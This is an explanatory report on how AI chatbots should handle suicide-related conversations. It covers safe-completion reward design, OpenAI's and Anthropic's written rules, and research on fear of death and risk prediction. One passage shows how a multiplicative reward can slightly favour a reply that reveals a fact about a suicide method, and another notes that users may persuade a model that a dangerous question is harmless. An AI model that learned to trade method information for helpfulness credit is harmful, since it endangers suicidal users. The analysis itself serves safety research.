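OpenAI's general technique for this is safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. The researchers take a prompt on a sensitive topic, attach OpenAI's written policy for that topic, and have a model reason about the policy before it replies. That model can answer in full, give only general information, or refuse, explain why and suggest alternatives. A separate model checks the replies, and the researchers discard the unsafe ones. They then train the new model on the remaining replies, with the policy removed from the prompts, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

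The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The score is the product of helpfulness and safety, *r* = *h* × *s*, so a useful but fully dangerous answer (*h* = 1, *s* = 0) and a safe but useless refusal (*h* = 0, *s* = 1) both score 0. If the researchers added the two values instead, both replies would score 1.

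Multiplication can go wrong when a reply is only slightly unsafe. Yuan and colleagues give intermediate safety scores to minor or borderline violations, and such a reply can still earn credit for doing what the user asked. Suppose that a suicidal user asks about a method, and that the model could give either of these replies (the scores are invented):

| Reply | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*h* × *s*) |
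|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals one useful fact about the method | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Supports the user and reveals nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Training would slightly favour the reply that reveals the fact. It favours the unsafe reply whenever that reply's safety score is greater than the safe reply's helpfulness divided by its own, here 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. A developer could prevent this by treating any method information as a definite violation with a safety score of 0. It could also stop giving credit for doing what a suicidal user asked. Whether the chatbot learns to withhold method information therefore depends on how strictly the developer writes its suicide policy and grades replies against it, as well as on the formula.

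The technique worked well on the topics that Yuan and colleagues tested. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On prompts with clearly harmful intent, the safe-completion version was more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale, and overall safety was similar. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its replies to prompts about illicit behaviour as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

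Its mistakes also tended to be less serious. In a test on biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of the unsafe replies from GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, as moderately or highly harmful. The figure for o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, was 42.7%. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the training may explain only part of the gap.

These results provide little evidence about conversations with suicidal people. Suicide was missing from the listed test topics, and the four-point scale measured how far a reply served the user's stated goal. A reply that offered only general guidance on well-being scored 2, and one that provided alternatives advancing the user's goal scored 3. If the user's goal is to die, a good reply should not advance it. A test for these conversations would need a different measure of helpfulness, such as whether the reply made the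 user more likely to contact someone.

The graders also score one reply at a time. A model could give dozens of replies that each reveal nothing, yet together help a user rehearse an attempt. Training will not discourage this pattern unless the prompt includes the earlier conversation and the policy requires graders to look for it. Ending conversations, as the Raines demand, would address the risk directly. A company that wants its chatbot to keep talking needs another approach, perhaps training the model to move the conversation away from a scene the user keeps returning to.

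#### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) used a request for self-harm instructions as an example of one that could cause harm if the model simply obeyed. OpenAI acknowledged that in such cases empowering the user conflicts with preventing harm. Under the spec, the model should normally follow instructions, except in certain categories that call for refusal or safe completion.

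OpenAI announced the current version on October 29 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). This version organizes the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty, human agency and care. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute limits. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. A factual question from a suicidal adult is one of those cases, because harm minimization, honesty and agency can each support a different reply.

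Anthropic's main document is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Anthropic does set some firm minimums. One is that when someone's life is at risk, Claude should always give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. For most other decisions, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the likely benefits and harms. For example, it recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the reply that would be best across the whole group.

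A firm rule against method information is easier to test and harder to argue with, but it may block a harmless question that the company did not foresee. A model using judgement can recognize that a question is harmless, but a user may be able to persuade it that a dangerous question is harmless too. Companies can combine the two approaches by setting a fixed limit on method information and leaving the tone and direction of the conversation to the model's judgement. The two companies' published positions on suicide are closer than their general philosophies, since both want the model to respond to the person and direct them to human help.

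### Answering some questions for some people

Many people who ask about suicide methods are not suicidal. A clinician may need to judge how much danger a patient is in, and a researcher may study trends in deaths. Moderators have to recognize method information to remove it from a website. Novelists write about suicide, and worried relatives want to know what to lock away. A blanket rule treats all of them as if they were in danger, and it hinders some who are trying to prevent a suicide.

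OpenAI has endorsed part of this argument. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, it wrote that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or others. Altman applied this thinking to suicide in his post that September, summing up the company's approach as "treat our adult users like adults". For example, he wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult who asks for help with a story that depicts a suicide, even though by default it should not give instructions for suicide. This exception is narrower than it may sound, because a story can depict a suicide without containing any method information.

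In an interview with Tucker Carlson the same month, Altman said it would be reasonable for ChatGPT to refuse certain questions from minors, and perhaps from adults in a fragile state, even if they said they were writing a story or doing medical research. OpenAI's position on adults therefore depends on its being able to tell which of them are in a fragile state.

Anthropic's constitution leaves room for exceptions based on a person's role. For example, Claude can give more latitude on medication questions when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, though it should bear in mind that people may pretend to be one. The constitution also distinguishes users from the businesses that build products on Claude, which take on responsibility for how people use those products. A hospital that gives a clinical tool only to its staff has already checked who they are, while a public chatbot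 usually has only the user's word. A company could therefore answer clinicians' questions in the hospital's tool and withhold the same information from the public.

Some supporters base their case on autonomy instead of professional need. Anthropic's constitution says that when a legal activity is dangerous only to the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally err on the side of that person's autonomy. Mowshowitz quotes a related passage that OpenAI added to the Model Spec in October 2026. It warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

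Neither company concludes that a model should help an adult die. The same passage in the Model Spec tells the model to consider how the user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think more deliberately. A suicidal crisis can be short, so what someone asks for during one may differ from what they would want a week later. Respect for autonomy could therefore support slowing the person down. It gives a model more reason to speak honestly about the person's situation, and not to pretend to know their mind, than to supply a method.

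The autonomy argument is stronger where assisted dying is legal. An adult who meets the conditions there can lawfully choose it, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss it may keep them from understanding the law or finding a doctor. Altman told Carlson that he could imagine ChatGPT explaining the legal options to a terminally ill person in such a country, but said he had no ready answer and might change his mind. Even this would not require information about methods, because questions about eligibility, waiting periods and how to apply are about law and medical services, and doctors assess each request.

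The main objection to answering some people is that a chatbot will sometimes be wrong about who is asking. Whether an answer is still worthwhile depends on how often this happens and how much harm it does. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the people who send a particular question are suicidal. Let *b* be the average benefit of an answer to each of the others, and *c* the average harm it does to each suicidal person. Answering does more good than harm when (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *c*, or equivalently when

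*p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If the average harm is 500 times the average benefit, answering is worthwhile only when fewer than 1 in 501 people who send the question are suicidal. *c* could be far larger for a detailed question about a method, and a public chatbot would be very unlikely to meet the condition. If a relative asks a general question about making a home safer, *c* could be close to zero or even negative, since a suicidal person might use the answer to protect themselves. The formula does not include a method for comparing a death with a novelist's inconvenience, and some people would reject any rule that weighs one against the other.

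### Four factual questions behind the disagreement

People who weigh lives, honesty and freedom the same way can still prefer different policies, because they may disagree about four factual questions.

The Raines' broadest demand would make most sense if conversation itself reduced fear of suicide, because withholding information would then not be enough. If only long and vivid rehearsal reduces fear, a chatbot can keep talking as long as it avoids such rehearsal. If conversation has no such effect, ending it would have to be justified by other dangers, such as encouragement, dependency or mistakes about method information.

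Exceptions for particular people depend more on whether anyone can detect the capability for suicide. A company that could reliably identify the users most able to act on suicidal thoughts could protect them closely and give everyone else more freedom. If it could not, its rule on method information would have to allow for the possibility that an adult who seems calm and gives a good reason for asking is still at high risk. Detection matters less if the chatbot refuses to discuss suicide at all, although it still has to recognize the subject.

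People also disagree about whether method information raises the risk of suicide, and by how much. Anyone can find some of it online, so supporters of exceptions can argue that one more source makes little difference. Opponents can reply that a chatbot, unlike a web page, answers follow-up questions and adapts its answers to the person. How much the information raises the risk determines *c* in the formula above. If the effect is large, the harm from even rare mistakes about who is asking would outweigh the benefit to everyone else, but if it is small, strict withholding hinders clinicians, moderators and relatives while protecting few people.

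Finally, refusal may itself do harm. A user who has told nobody else might take it as a rejection and stop looking for help, or might call the crisis line and reach someone better able to help than any chatbot. If users commonly stop looking for help, a policy of refusing the subject could endanger more people than it protects. The Raines' demand looks much stronger if users commonly call the crisis line, because ending the conversation would then move people towards human help.

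## Whether exposure reduces fear, and whether conversation counts as exposure

Most research on habituation and suicide concerns physical pain, and a smaller amount concerns people who imagine their own suicide. Trials of talking about suicide have mostly tested whether it upsets people or gives them suicidal thoughts, rather than whether it reduces their fear.

### Pain and self-injury

People who injure themselves tend to be less sensitive to pain. Kao, Mürner-Lavanchy and colleagues (2024), in *Pain sensitivity as a state marker and predictor for adolescent non-suicidal self-injury*, cite a meta-analysis in which people who self-harmed had a higher pain threshold (the point at which something starts to hurt) and a higher pain tolerance (the most pain a person will put up with) than people who did not. Studies do not always find a difference in tolerance, the measure that matters most to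 Joiner's theory. In *Augmented pain inhibition and higher integration of pain modulatory brain networks*, the temperature at which heat began to hurt was about 1.5°C higher for women who self-injured than for other women, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much heat they could tolerate.

The reduced sensitivity may have arisen because repeated injury accustomed people to pain, as the theory says, or because people who felt less pain to begin with found it easier to start injuring themselves. Researchers cannot separate these explanations by comparing groups at a single point in time. Franklin, Hessel and Prinstein, in *Clarifying the role of pain tolerance in suicidal capability*, tested 67 undergraduates and found that pain tolerance, but not pain threshold or the perceived intensity of pain, partly accounted for the link between painful past experiences and acquired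 capability. The result held after they removed the question about pain tolerance from the capability questionnaire, so it did not come just from measuring the same thing twice. But the same pattern would appear if people with naturally high tolerance were more likely to have painful experiences.

Following people over time is more informative. Kao and colleagues tested 66 adolescents in treatment for self-injury twice, a year apart. Each placed a hand on a slowly warming plate and reported when it began to hurt (pain threshold) and when the pain became unbearable (pain tolerance). By the end of the year, the group reported fewer days of self-injury. If self-injury had been dulling their pain, those who reduced it most should have regained the most sensitivity, but changes in self-injury predicted neither threshold nor tolerance at the second test. However, adolescents whose pain threshold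 rose reported more self-injury in the final month, with the number of days roughly doubling for each standard deviation of increase. Kao and colleagues take this as support for the idea that low sensitivity is a risk factor for self-injury and not simply its result.

The study does not rule out habituation. Participants had already been injuring themselves for about two years on average, so most of the change could have happened before the first test. The plate also switched off automatically to prevent injury, which hid any differences among the most tolerant participants. Other longitudinal studies have had mixed results. In a smaller, earlier study, pain tolerance rose in the adolescents who reduced their self-injury most. In a study of young adults, higher tolerance at the start predicted more forms of self-injury a year later. Kao and colleagues recommend following at-risk adolescents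 who have injured themselves rarely or not at all.

Randomly assigning people to different amounts of exposure would give the best evidence of cause, but researchers can't ethically do this with self-injury. Smith, Wolford-Clevenger and colleagues (2015), in *An exploratory analysis of the relations between the rate of physiological habituation*, reasoned that people who habituate quickly might develop the capability for suicide more easily. They played repeated bursts of white noise to depressed, suicidal participants and recorded how fast their startle response faded. The speed of habituation was not associated with acquired capability. This is only slight evidence against the theory, because getting used to a noise may have little to do with losing a fear of death, and even people who habituate quickly would need painful or frightening experiences to habituate to.

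These studies support a link between self-injury and reduced sensitivity to pain, but they do not establish that one causes the other. They also have limited relevance to chatbots, because a conversation causes no physical pain. A chatbot could reduce a user's fear only through what the user imagines.

### Imagining one's own suicide

Many suicidal people think about suicide in pictures as well as words. Schmaal, Paulik and colleagues (2026), in *Rescripting Suicidal Mental Imagery in Young People*, cite estimates that about 75% to 90% of adults in clinical samples with mood disorders and suicidal ideation have such images, as do 63% to 98% of adolescents and young adults in similar samples. Because these images are so common, they cannot by themselves identify the minority who will attempt suicide. Schmaal and colleagues suggest that repeatedly imagining an attempt could lower the fear of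 death, but could also make suicide come to mind more easily or seem more achievable.

*Non-suicidal self-injury and its relation to suicide through acquired capability* (Moseley, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of the theory's claim about mental practice. The researchers surveyed 314 autistic and 312 non-autistic adults about self-injury, suicide attempts and three aspects of acquired capability: pain tolerance, reduced fear of death by suicide, and mental rehearsal of suicide plans. People who had injured themselves more often scored higher on all three. Reduced fear and rehearsal helped to explain why those people had also made more suicide attempts, but pain tolerance did not, although the theory treats it as a component of acquired capability.

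Even reduced fear and rehearsal explained only part of the link between self-injury and suicide attempts. Moseley and colleagues scored self-injury from 0 (never) to 7 (50 times or more) and lifetime suicide attempts from 0 (none) to 4 (five or more). Each additional point for self-injury was associated with a 0.10-point higher attempts score after accounting for all three aspects of capability. Reduced fear and rehearsal each accounted for only another 0.01 to 0.03 points. Self-injury may therefore raise the risk of suicide attempts in other ways, or something else may lead to both.

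Severity of distress could explain the link. Someone in worse distress may injure themselves more, imagine suicide more and make more attempts, even if the imagining has no effect. Moseley and colleagues adjusted for current symptoms of depression, but these are a poor guide to how someone felt at the time of an attempt, which in the autistic group was on average about ten and a half years earlier. The attempt itself may also have reduced their fear.

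Another analysis of the same autistic participants suggests that rehearsal and fear play different roles. Moseley, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *The relevance of the interpersonal theory of suicide*, found that rehearsal was one of the factors associated with more suicidal thoughts in the past year. Reduced fear distinguished people who had attempted suicide that year from people who had only thought about it, although just 28 participants had made a recent attempt. These results suggest that rehearsal is at least as much a feature of suicidal thinking as a part of the ability to act on it. One reason may be that the questionnaire measures rehearsal partly by asking whether people have considered ways to die. Someone who had planned a great deal but done very little vivid imagining could still agree.

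#### Imagery from one hour to the next

Bayliss came closer to showing the order of events by asking 75 Australian adults about their thoughts four times a day for two weeks. All had experienced suicidal ideation or attempted suicide. At each prompt they rated, from 0 to 4, whether they had pictured themselves preparing for self-harm or a suicide attempt in the past 15 minutes, and said whether they wanted to die by suicide. When a person's imagery rating was one point above their average, the odds that they also reported wanting to die were about five times as high. Their odds of wanting to die at the next prompt, about three hours later, were 1.4 times as high after adjustment for whether they already wanted to die.

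Comparing people with themselves controls for lasting differences between them, such as temperament or a history of abuse, but not for changes over the course of a day. For example, an argument in the afternoon could bring on the images first and the wish to die later. The result also does not test the habituation claim, which requires that people become less afraid after a period of intense imagery, not more suicidal.

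Experiments in other fields provide better evidence that imagery can cause action. *Imagery about suicide in depression* cites studies in which people who imagined voting, revising for an exam or signing up for cable television were more likely to do it. Few people fear these things, so imagining them must work other than by reducing fear. If the same is true of suicide, the danger of rehearsing it with a chatbot would fit O'Connor and Kirtley's account better than Joiner's account of habituation.

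#### Images that frighten and images that comfort

Some people become more afraid when they picture their own suicide in detail. *The Meaning of Mental Imagery in Acute Suicidal Episodes* (Nilsson, Waern and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with eight people who had attempted suicide, each lasting between eight and 14 hours in total. Some of their images had drawn them towards suicide. Others had held them back by frightening them or reminding them of someone they loved. All but one participant described both kinds. One had called a health service after an image made death seem serious and threatening. These are memories from a small number of survivors, but they show that a vivid image does not always reduce fear. They also suggest that a chatbot that tries to calm someone frightened by such an image could weaken a fear that is keeping them alive.

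In *First-Hand Accounts of Suicidal Mental Imagery* (Carey, Keogh and Doyle, 2026), 15 adults in Ireland described both distressing and comforting images, and regarded the comforting ones as more dangerous. Opponent-process theory would predict comfort after many repetitions, once relief has grown stronger than fear. But an image of escape could also be comforting the first time, without any habituation. Carey and colleagues refer to the "habituation effects" of imagery, but interviews at one point in a person's life cannot distinguish these possibilities. In either case, a user who describes their own death calmly is not necessarily in less danger than one who is frightened by it.

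### Whether fear can change within days

In Joiner's theory, acquired capability builds up gradually and then persists. If fear of death barely changes from week to week, a few conversations are unlikely to affect it much. The studies Bayliss reviews partly support this. Fearlessness about death was stable over eight weeks in one study and over two years in another. A third study found weekly changes in fearlessness and pain tolerance, but both returned to their starting levels within 90 days. In a fourth, which measured fearlessness every three days for 15 days, the group's average stayed between 348 and 365 on a scale that runs to 700.

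A stable average can hide large changes in individuals, since one person's fear may rise as another's falls. Studies that question people repeatedly can separate the two by calculating how much of the variation in scores lies within people. If one person always rates their fearlessness at 4 and another always rates it at 0, all of the variation is between people and the within-person share is 0%. If both move up and down around the same average, the share is 100%. Winstone, Heron and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors*, reviewed 53 studies of this type and found three estimates for fearlessness about death, from Rogers, from Bayliss, and from Spangenberg and colleagues:

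| Study | Participants | Ratings of fearlessness | Variation within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | 237 adults with recent suicidal thoughts | 6 a day for 14 days | 12% |
| Bayliss | 75 adults with past or current suicidal thoughts or attempts | 4 a day for 14 days | 31% |
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 79 psychiatric inpatients | 1 a day for 6 days | 53% |

Fear of death therefore changes over days, but the estimates are too far apart to say how much. The studies differed in their participants and in how often participants were questioned. Short questionnaires also exaggerate change, because someone whose fear is constant may choose 2 in the morning and 3 in the evening. In Bayliss's study, the within-person share of 31% means that people typically differed from their own average by about 0.8 points on the 0-to-4 scale. From one prompt to the next, fearlessness rose by at least one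 point about 17% of the time and by at least two points about 6% of the time.

Practical capability changed more. In the same study, 45% of the variation in people's ratings of their access to means was change within the same person over time. This makes sense because access can change in an afternoon. A chatbot therefore has reason to ask about access each time a user is in crisis, rather than rely on an answer from the week before.

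Habituation should accumulate with exposure, so short-term changes in fear are not evidence of it. Fear that rises and falls and then returns to its starting level looks more like an effect of mood, alcohol or circumstances. A temporary loss of fear could still be dangerous while it lasts, but it could happen without a chatbot causing it.

Bayliss's study also tested the effect of brief exposure, though it wasn't designed to. Participants answered an average of about 41 sets of questions in two weeks, each about their fear of death, their ability to kill themselves, their access to means and their suicidal images. If short reminders of suicide were enough to reduce fear, fearlessness should have risen, but Bayliss found no significant trend over time in any aspect of capability. No participant reported a suicide attempt, although five reported self-harm. The study had no comparison group,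 and people who found the questions upsetting may have dropped out, so this is weak evidence of safety. Still, answering questions repeatedly over two weeks is more like a user's repeated contact with a chatbot than a single clinical interview is. Winstone and colleagues also write that there is no strong evidence that repeatedly reporting one's mental state in such studies is harmful.

### Asking people about suicide

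Research has not supported the common worry that asking someone about suicide will put the idea into their head. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined results from 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* covered 18 studies and found a small benefit. After exposure to suicide-related content, participants' suicidal ideation fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their odds of suicidal behaviour were lower. The reduction in ideation was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. Some participants might have improved without the questions, so the absence of harm is a safer conclusion than the benefit.

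The strongest design is a randomized trial, because it compares people who were asked about suicide with similar people who were not. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes one by Gould and colleagues, who tested a suicide screening programme for young people. Those who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than those who did not. Among students at high risk because of depression, substance use or a past attempt, the questions caused no additional distress and may have reduced it.

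This is good evidence against a rule that stops a chatbot from asking whether a user is suicidal, but much weaker evidence that long conversations about methods are safe. Participants answered screening questions from researchers or a questionnaire in a fixed order, and then the questions ended. A chatbot user chooses the topic and can keep asking for more detail for hours, and trials of the standard questions cannot show what effect that has.

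The outcomes also differ. Suicidal ideation and distress relate mainly to the desire to die, whereas the theory links exposure to reduced fear. After a conversation, a user might feel less alone and less suicidal, but also be slightly less afraid of suicide the next time the desire returned. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a study that showed participants words or images related to self-injury, which is closer to the content of a conversation about methods. The study found no appreciable change in their desire to die, but that result doesn't show whether they became less afraid.

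### Exposure as a treatment

Therapists sometimes ask patients to bring their suicidal images to mind deliberately. In a treatment called imagery rescripting, the patient describes the image in detail, then works with the therapist on a different ending and rehearses that instead. Schmaal and colleagues tried this with young people aged 16 to 25 who had mood disorders and recent suicidal ideation. Of the eleven who completed it, 73% said the sessions were not distressing, none felt less safe afterwards, and none had more severe suicidal ideation at follow-up than at the start. On average, severity fell by 62.5%. Two serious adverse events occurred during the study, and the researchers judged both unrelated to the treatment.

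The study had only 11 patients and no control group, so it cannot show that rescripting caused the improvement. But Schmaal and colleagues also describe a randomized trial of another treatment, in which adults with depressive symptoms held a suicidal image in mind while making eye movements, to make the image less emotionally intense and less intrusive. The treatment reduced suicidal images and suicidal ideation.

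These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the habituation claim. If reducing the emotional force of a suicidal image made people more capable of suicide, therapists would be increasing their patients' capability. They may be doing so, but also reducing patients' desire to die by enough to compensate. Or being less disturbed by an image may differ from being less afraid of the act, since a person can stop dreading an unwanted mental picture and still be terrified of dying. Neither explanation is established, and testing either would require researchers to measure fear of suicide separately from distress about the image.

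The treatment also differs from a chatbot conversation. Therapists in the pilot study checked for acute risk at the start of every session and postponed the session if they found it. They worked only on images that made the patient more likely to act, and left alone those that discouraged suicide. The patient then rehearsed an ending that involved safety, coping or contact with other people. A chatbot that helps a user repeatedly write the same scene with the death left in activates the image in a similar way, but the user rehearses the opposite ending. The success of rescripting is therefore not evidence that this is safe. It does suggest that where a conversation about a suicidal image leads may matter more than whether the image comes up.

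### Measuring the effect of a chatbot

Neither the diary studies nor the reviews of asking about suicide measured acquired capability before and after people used a chatbot. None of the 53 studies that Winstone and colleagues reviewed concerned chatbots, although their search ended in March 2024 and newer research may exist. For now, the claim that chatbot conversations reduce fear of suicide rests on an analogy with self-injury and private imagery, where the causal evidence is weak. The claim is plausible enough to justify keeping a chatbot out of long, repeated rehearsals of a user's death, but the evidence is much too weak to show that a chatbot should end a conversation as soon as suicide comes up.

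With users' consent, researchers could test the claim by combining daily ratings of fear with chatbot records to see whether a person was less afraid of suicide after an evening of detailed conversation about it than after other evenings. A bad evening might cause both the conversation and the loss of fear, so a company could also randomly assign some users to a version of its chatbot that moves sooner from a scene the person keeps returning to, to their present situation. Everyone would get the same crisis support. If fear of suicide fell more over several weeks among users of the ordinary version, that would be direct evidence that conversation can act as exposure.

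## How well measured capability predicts suicide attempts

According to Joiner's theory, acquired capability separates people who act on suicidal thoughts from the larger number who do not. A good measure of it should therefore predict which people who want to die are most likely to attempt suicide. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by asking people about past attempts, and the results are mixed. The few studies that followed people over time have given the theory little support. This is a problem for any policy that loosens a chatbot's rules for users who seem unlikely to act.

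### How researchers measure capability

The most widely used questionnaire is the Acquired Capability for Suicide Scale, which Joiner and others published in 2009. It has 20 items and, as Bayliss and colleagues explain, combines fearlessness about death with painful and provocative events in the person's past. Only one item measures pain tolerance. Two people can get the same score, one because they have often been hurt and the other because they do not fear death. Some studies used only five or six items, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from the full scale.

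A seven-item revision from 2014 measures only fearlessness about death. A high score on this version is easier to interpret, but it omits pain tolerance, which is half of Joiner's definition. The German Capability for Suicide Questionnaire covers both. Of its 11 items, five are about fear of death (for example, whether the prospect of dying frightens the respondent), five are about pain (for example, whether they carry on when something hurts), and one is about whether they feel capable of suicide.

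Researchers are still developing new scales. Robison, Campione and colleagues designed the one in *Development and Validation of a Multidimensional Capability for Suicide Scale* to cover several parts of capability, because most of the reliable existing measures cover only one. The newer questionnaire on fearlessness about suicide is another example, and *Cross‐Sectional Psychometric Comparison of the Fearlessness About Suicide and Fearlessness About Death* compares it with the 2014 revision. All of these scales rely on what people believe about themselves. Someone who has never been in severe pain may not know how much they could bear, and someone who feels calm about death when filling in a form may be terrified in a crisis.

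#### Past attempts as a stand-in for capability

Many studies have measured capability by counting a person's past suicide attempts or self-injuries instead of using a questionnaire. In *Interpersonal theory of suicide*, Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues (2020) object that this risks confusing the causes of capability with its consequences. In Joiner's theory, an attempt requires capability and also increases it, so a past attempt could be a cause of capability or a consequence of it.

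Past attempts may also predict later ones for reasons unrelated to capability. Suppose severe, recurring depression causes repeated attempts and fear of death plays no part. People with more past attempts would still make more in the future, so a study that used past attempts to measure capability would seem to support the theory.

Some studies measure capability with something very close to the outcome it is meant to predict. *A systematic review of the predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory* (Ma, Batterham and colleagues, 2016) describes a British study of 191 detainees that used a range of self-damaging behaviours to represent capability and self-injury to represent suicide attempts. The study found that the behaviours predicted self-injury, which would be likely on almost any theory. Another study, of 313 patients at clinics and hospitals linked to a US Army medical centre,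 measured capability by the number of lifetime attempts and used a recent attempt as one of its outcomes.

### What the reviews found

Ma and colleagues reviewed 66 studies published between 2005 and mid-2015. They considered only tests that adjusted for the theory's other factors or for mental health measures such as depression, and counted how many gave a statistically significant result:

| Relationship tested | Tests | Significant |
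|---|---|---|
| Burdensomeness and suicidal ideation | 69 | 57 (83%) |
| Thwarted belongingness and suicidal ideation | 55 | 22 (40%) |
| Both of these combined and suicidal ideation | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Acquired capability and suicidal ideation | 21 | 12 (57%) |
| Acquired capability and suicide attempts | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| All three factors combined and suicide attempts | 7 | 3 (43%) |

The last row covers the theory's central prediction, that the three factors together raise the risk of an attempt by more than their separate effects would suggest. This is often called the three-way interaction. Only seven of the 206 tests in the review examined it, and three of those were significant. If there were no such effect, about one test in 20 would still be significant by chance, or 0.35 of the seven. Three is well above that, although journals may have been less willing to publish non-significant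 results, and one of the three significant results came from the army study that used past attempts to measure capability.

The two rows on capability alone fit the theory less well. Capability should be linked with attempts but not with suicidal thoughts, yet tests found a link with each about equally often. This may be partly because Ma and colleagues counted questionnaires that mixed thoughts with behaviour as measures of ideation. The studies that found a link between capability and attempts also tended to be smaller, with a median of about 146 participants compared with 226 in those that found none. If the link were real and similar across studies, the larger ones should have been more likely to detect it.

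Counting significant results gives a small study as much weight as a large one. A meta-analysis avoids this by combining effect sizes. Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017) did so for 122 published and unpublished samples in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of a decade of cross-national research*. The three-way interaction was significantly related to the number of past attempts, which supports the theory, but the effect was modest. Other combinations of the same factors predicted suicide risk about as well as the one Joiner proposed. The factors therefore appear to be related to suicidal behaviour, but the results do not show that they combine in the way the theory describes.

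Of the 66 studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 63 measured everything at a single point in time, as did 57 of the 90 that Bayliss and colleagues reviewed. These studies cannot show whether fearlessness came before or after the attempts.

#### Painful events and fearlessness

Bayliss and colleagues found that painful experiences distinguished people who had attempted suicide from those who had not better than fearlessness did. All seven studies that compared such groups on painful or provocative events found a difference. The one study that compared them on fearlessness about death alone, in emergency department patients, found none. In two studies that separated the parts of the Acquired Capability for Suicide Scale, past events distinguished people who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it, but fearlessness did not.

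This pattern is a problem for Joiner's explanation, in which painful events lead to attempts because they reduce fear and raise pain tolerance. If the events predict attempts but fearlessness does not, the events may lead to attempts in some other way, perhaps through trauma or drug use. The seven studies cannot show which explanation is right because none of them measured both the events and acquired capability. It is also possible that fearlessness matters only above a certain level. In one study that Bayliss and colleagues describe, it was related to lifetime attempts among people with high scores but not among those with average or low scores.

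Poor questionnaires could be hiding a real effect of capability. *From ideation to action*, a review by May and Victor, concludes that self-report measures of capability have given mixed results and that researchers need behavioural measures. Other proposed risk factors have also been hard to confirm. A 2016 meta-analysis by May and Klonsky found that only anxiety disorders, post-traumatic stress disorder, drug use disorders and a history of sexual abuse meaningfully distinguished people who had attempted suicide from people who had only thought about it.

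### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent research has not resolved the disagreement. *Exploring risk and protective factors which distinguish suicidal and self-harm behaviours* (Etherson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 92 studies comparing young people who had attempted suicide with those who had only thought about it. The factors that most consistently distinguished the groups were being female, self-injury without suicidal intent, abuse, violence and family problems. Self-injury did so in 12 of 15 studies. Fearlessness and pain tolerance were not among these factors.

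The review is compatible with Joiner's theory, since self-injury, abuse and violence should all increase capability, but it is equally compatible with the view that these experiences lead to attempts by making people more distressed or impulsive. Two of the studies that Etherson and colleagues include measured capability directly, with conflicting results. Among 3,435 Scottish adults aged 18 to 34, people who had attempted suicide had higher acquired capability than those who had only thought about it, and the odds of being in the attempt group rose by 10% for each extra point. Among 600 people in Iran, neither fearlessness nor acquired capability distinguished the groups, but practical capability did.

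The best recent result for the theory comes from a survey of 203 Danish psychiatric outpatients aged 13 to 19, of whom 68 had attempted suicide (Christiansen, Konieczna and colleagues, 2026, *Testing the integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour among Danish adolescents*). After adjustment for the study's other factors, fearlessness about death was linked to both suicidal thoughts and attempts, but more strongly to attempts. Pain tolerance was no longer significantly linked to either.

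Christiansen and colleagues also counted how many of six factors each patient had: fearlessness, pain tolerance, impulsivity, mental images of death, repeated self-injury, and exposure to suicidal behaviour in family or friends. Each additional factor multiplied the odds of having had suicidal thoughts without an attempt by 2.21, and the odds of having made an attempt by 3.94, both compared with having no suicidal history. Each additional factor therefore multiplied the odds of having made an attempt, rather than only having thought about it, by about 1.8 (3.94 divided by 2.21).

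This suggests that several factors together may be more informative than fearlessness alone. But the study shares a weakness with most earlier ones, because it measured patients' current fearlessness, while their attempts could have happened at any time in their lives.

### Following patients for a year

Forkmann and colleagues designed their study to avoid these problems. They measured the theory's three factors with questionnaires developed for that purpose, did so before the attempts they wanted to predict, and chose patients at high enough risk for a fair number to attempt suicide. Of the 531 patients they approached in 13 German hospitals, 72 were ineligible, 151 declined and 308 took part. Just under half were in hospital for severe suicidal ideation, and the rest had attempted suicide within the two weeks before admission.

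The patients completed the German capability questionnaire and others on burdensomeness, belongingness, depression, hopelessness and suicidal ideation. The researchers contacted them three times over the next 12 months to ask about new attempts. Of the 175 patients with complete information, 43 (about 25%) reported at least one new attempt.

The three-way interaction did not predict these attempts, and neither did overall capability, thwarted belongingness or any pair of factors. Compared with the others, patients who later attempted suicide had not been, on average, less afraid of death or more tolerant of pain by a statistically detectable amount. They had started with more depression, hopelessness, suicidal ideation and past attempts, and had scored higher on burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness.

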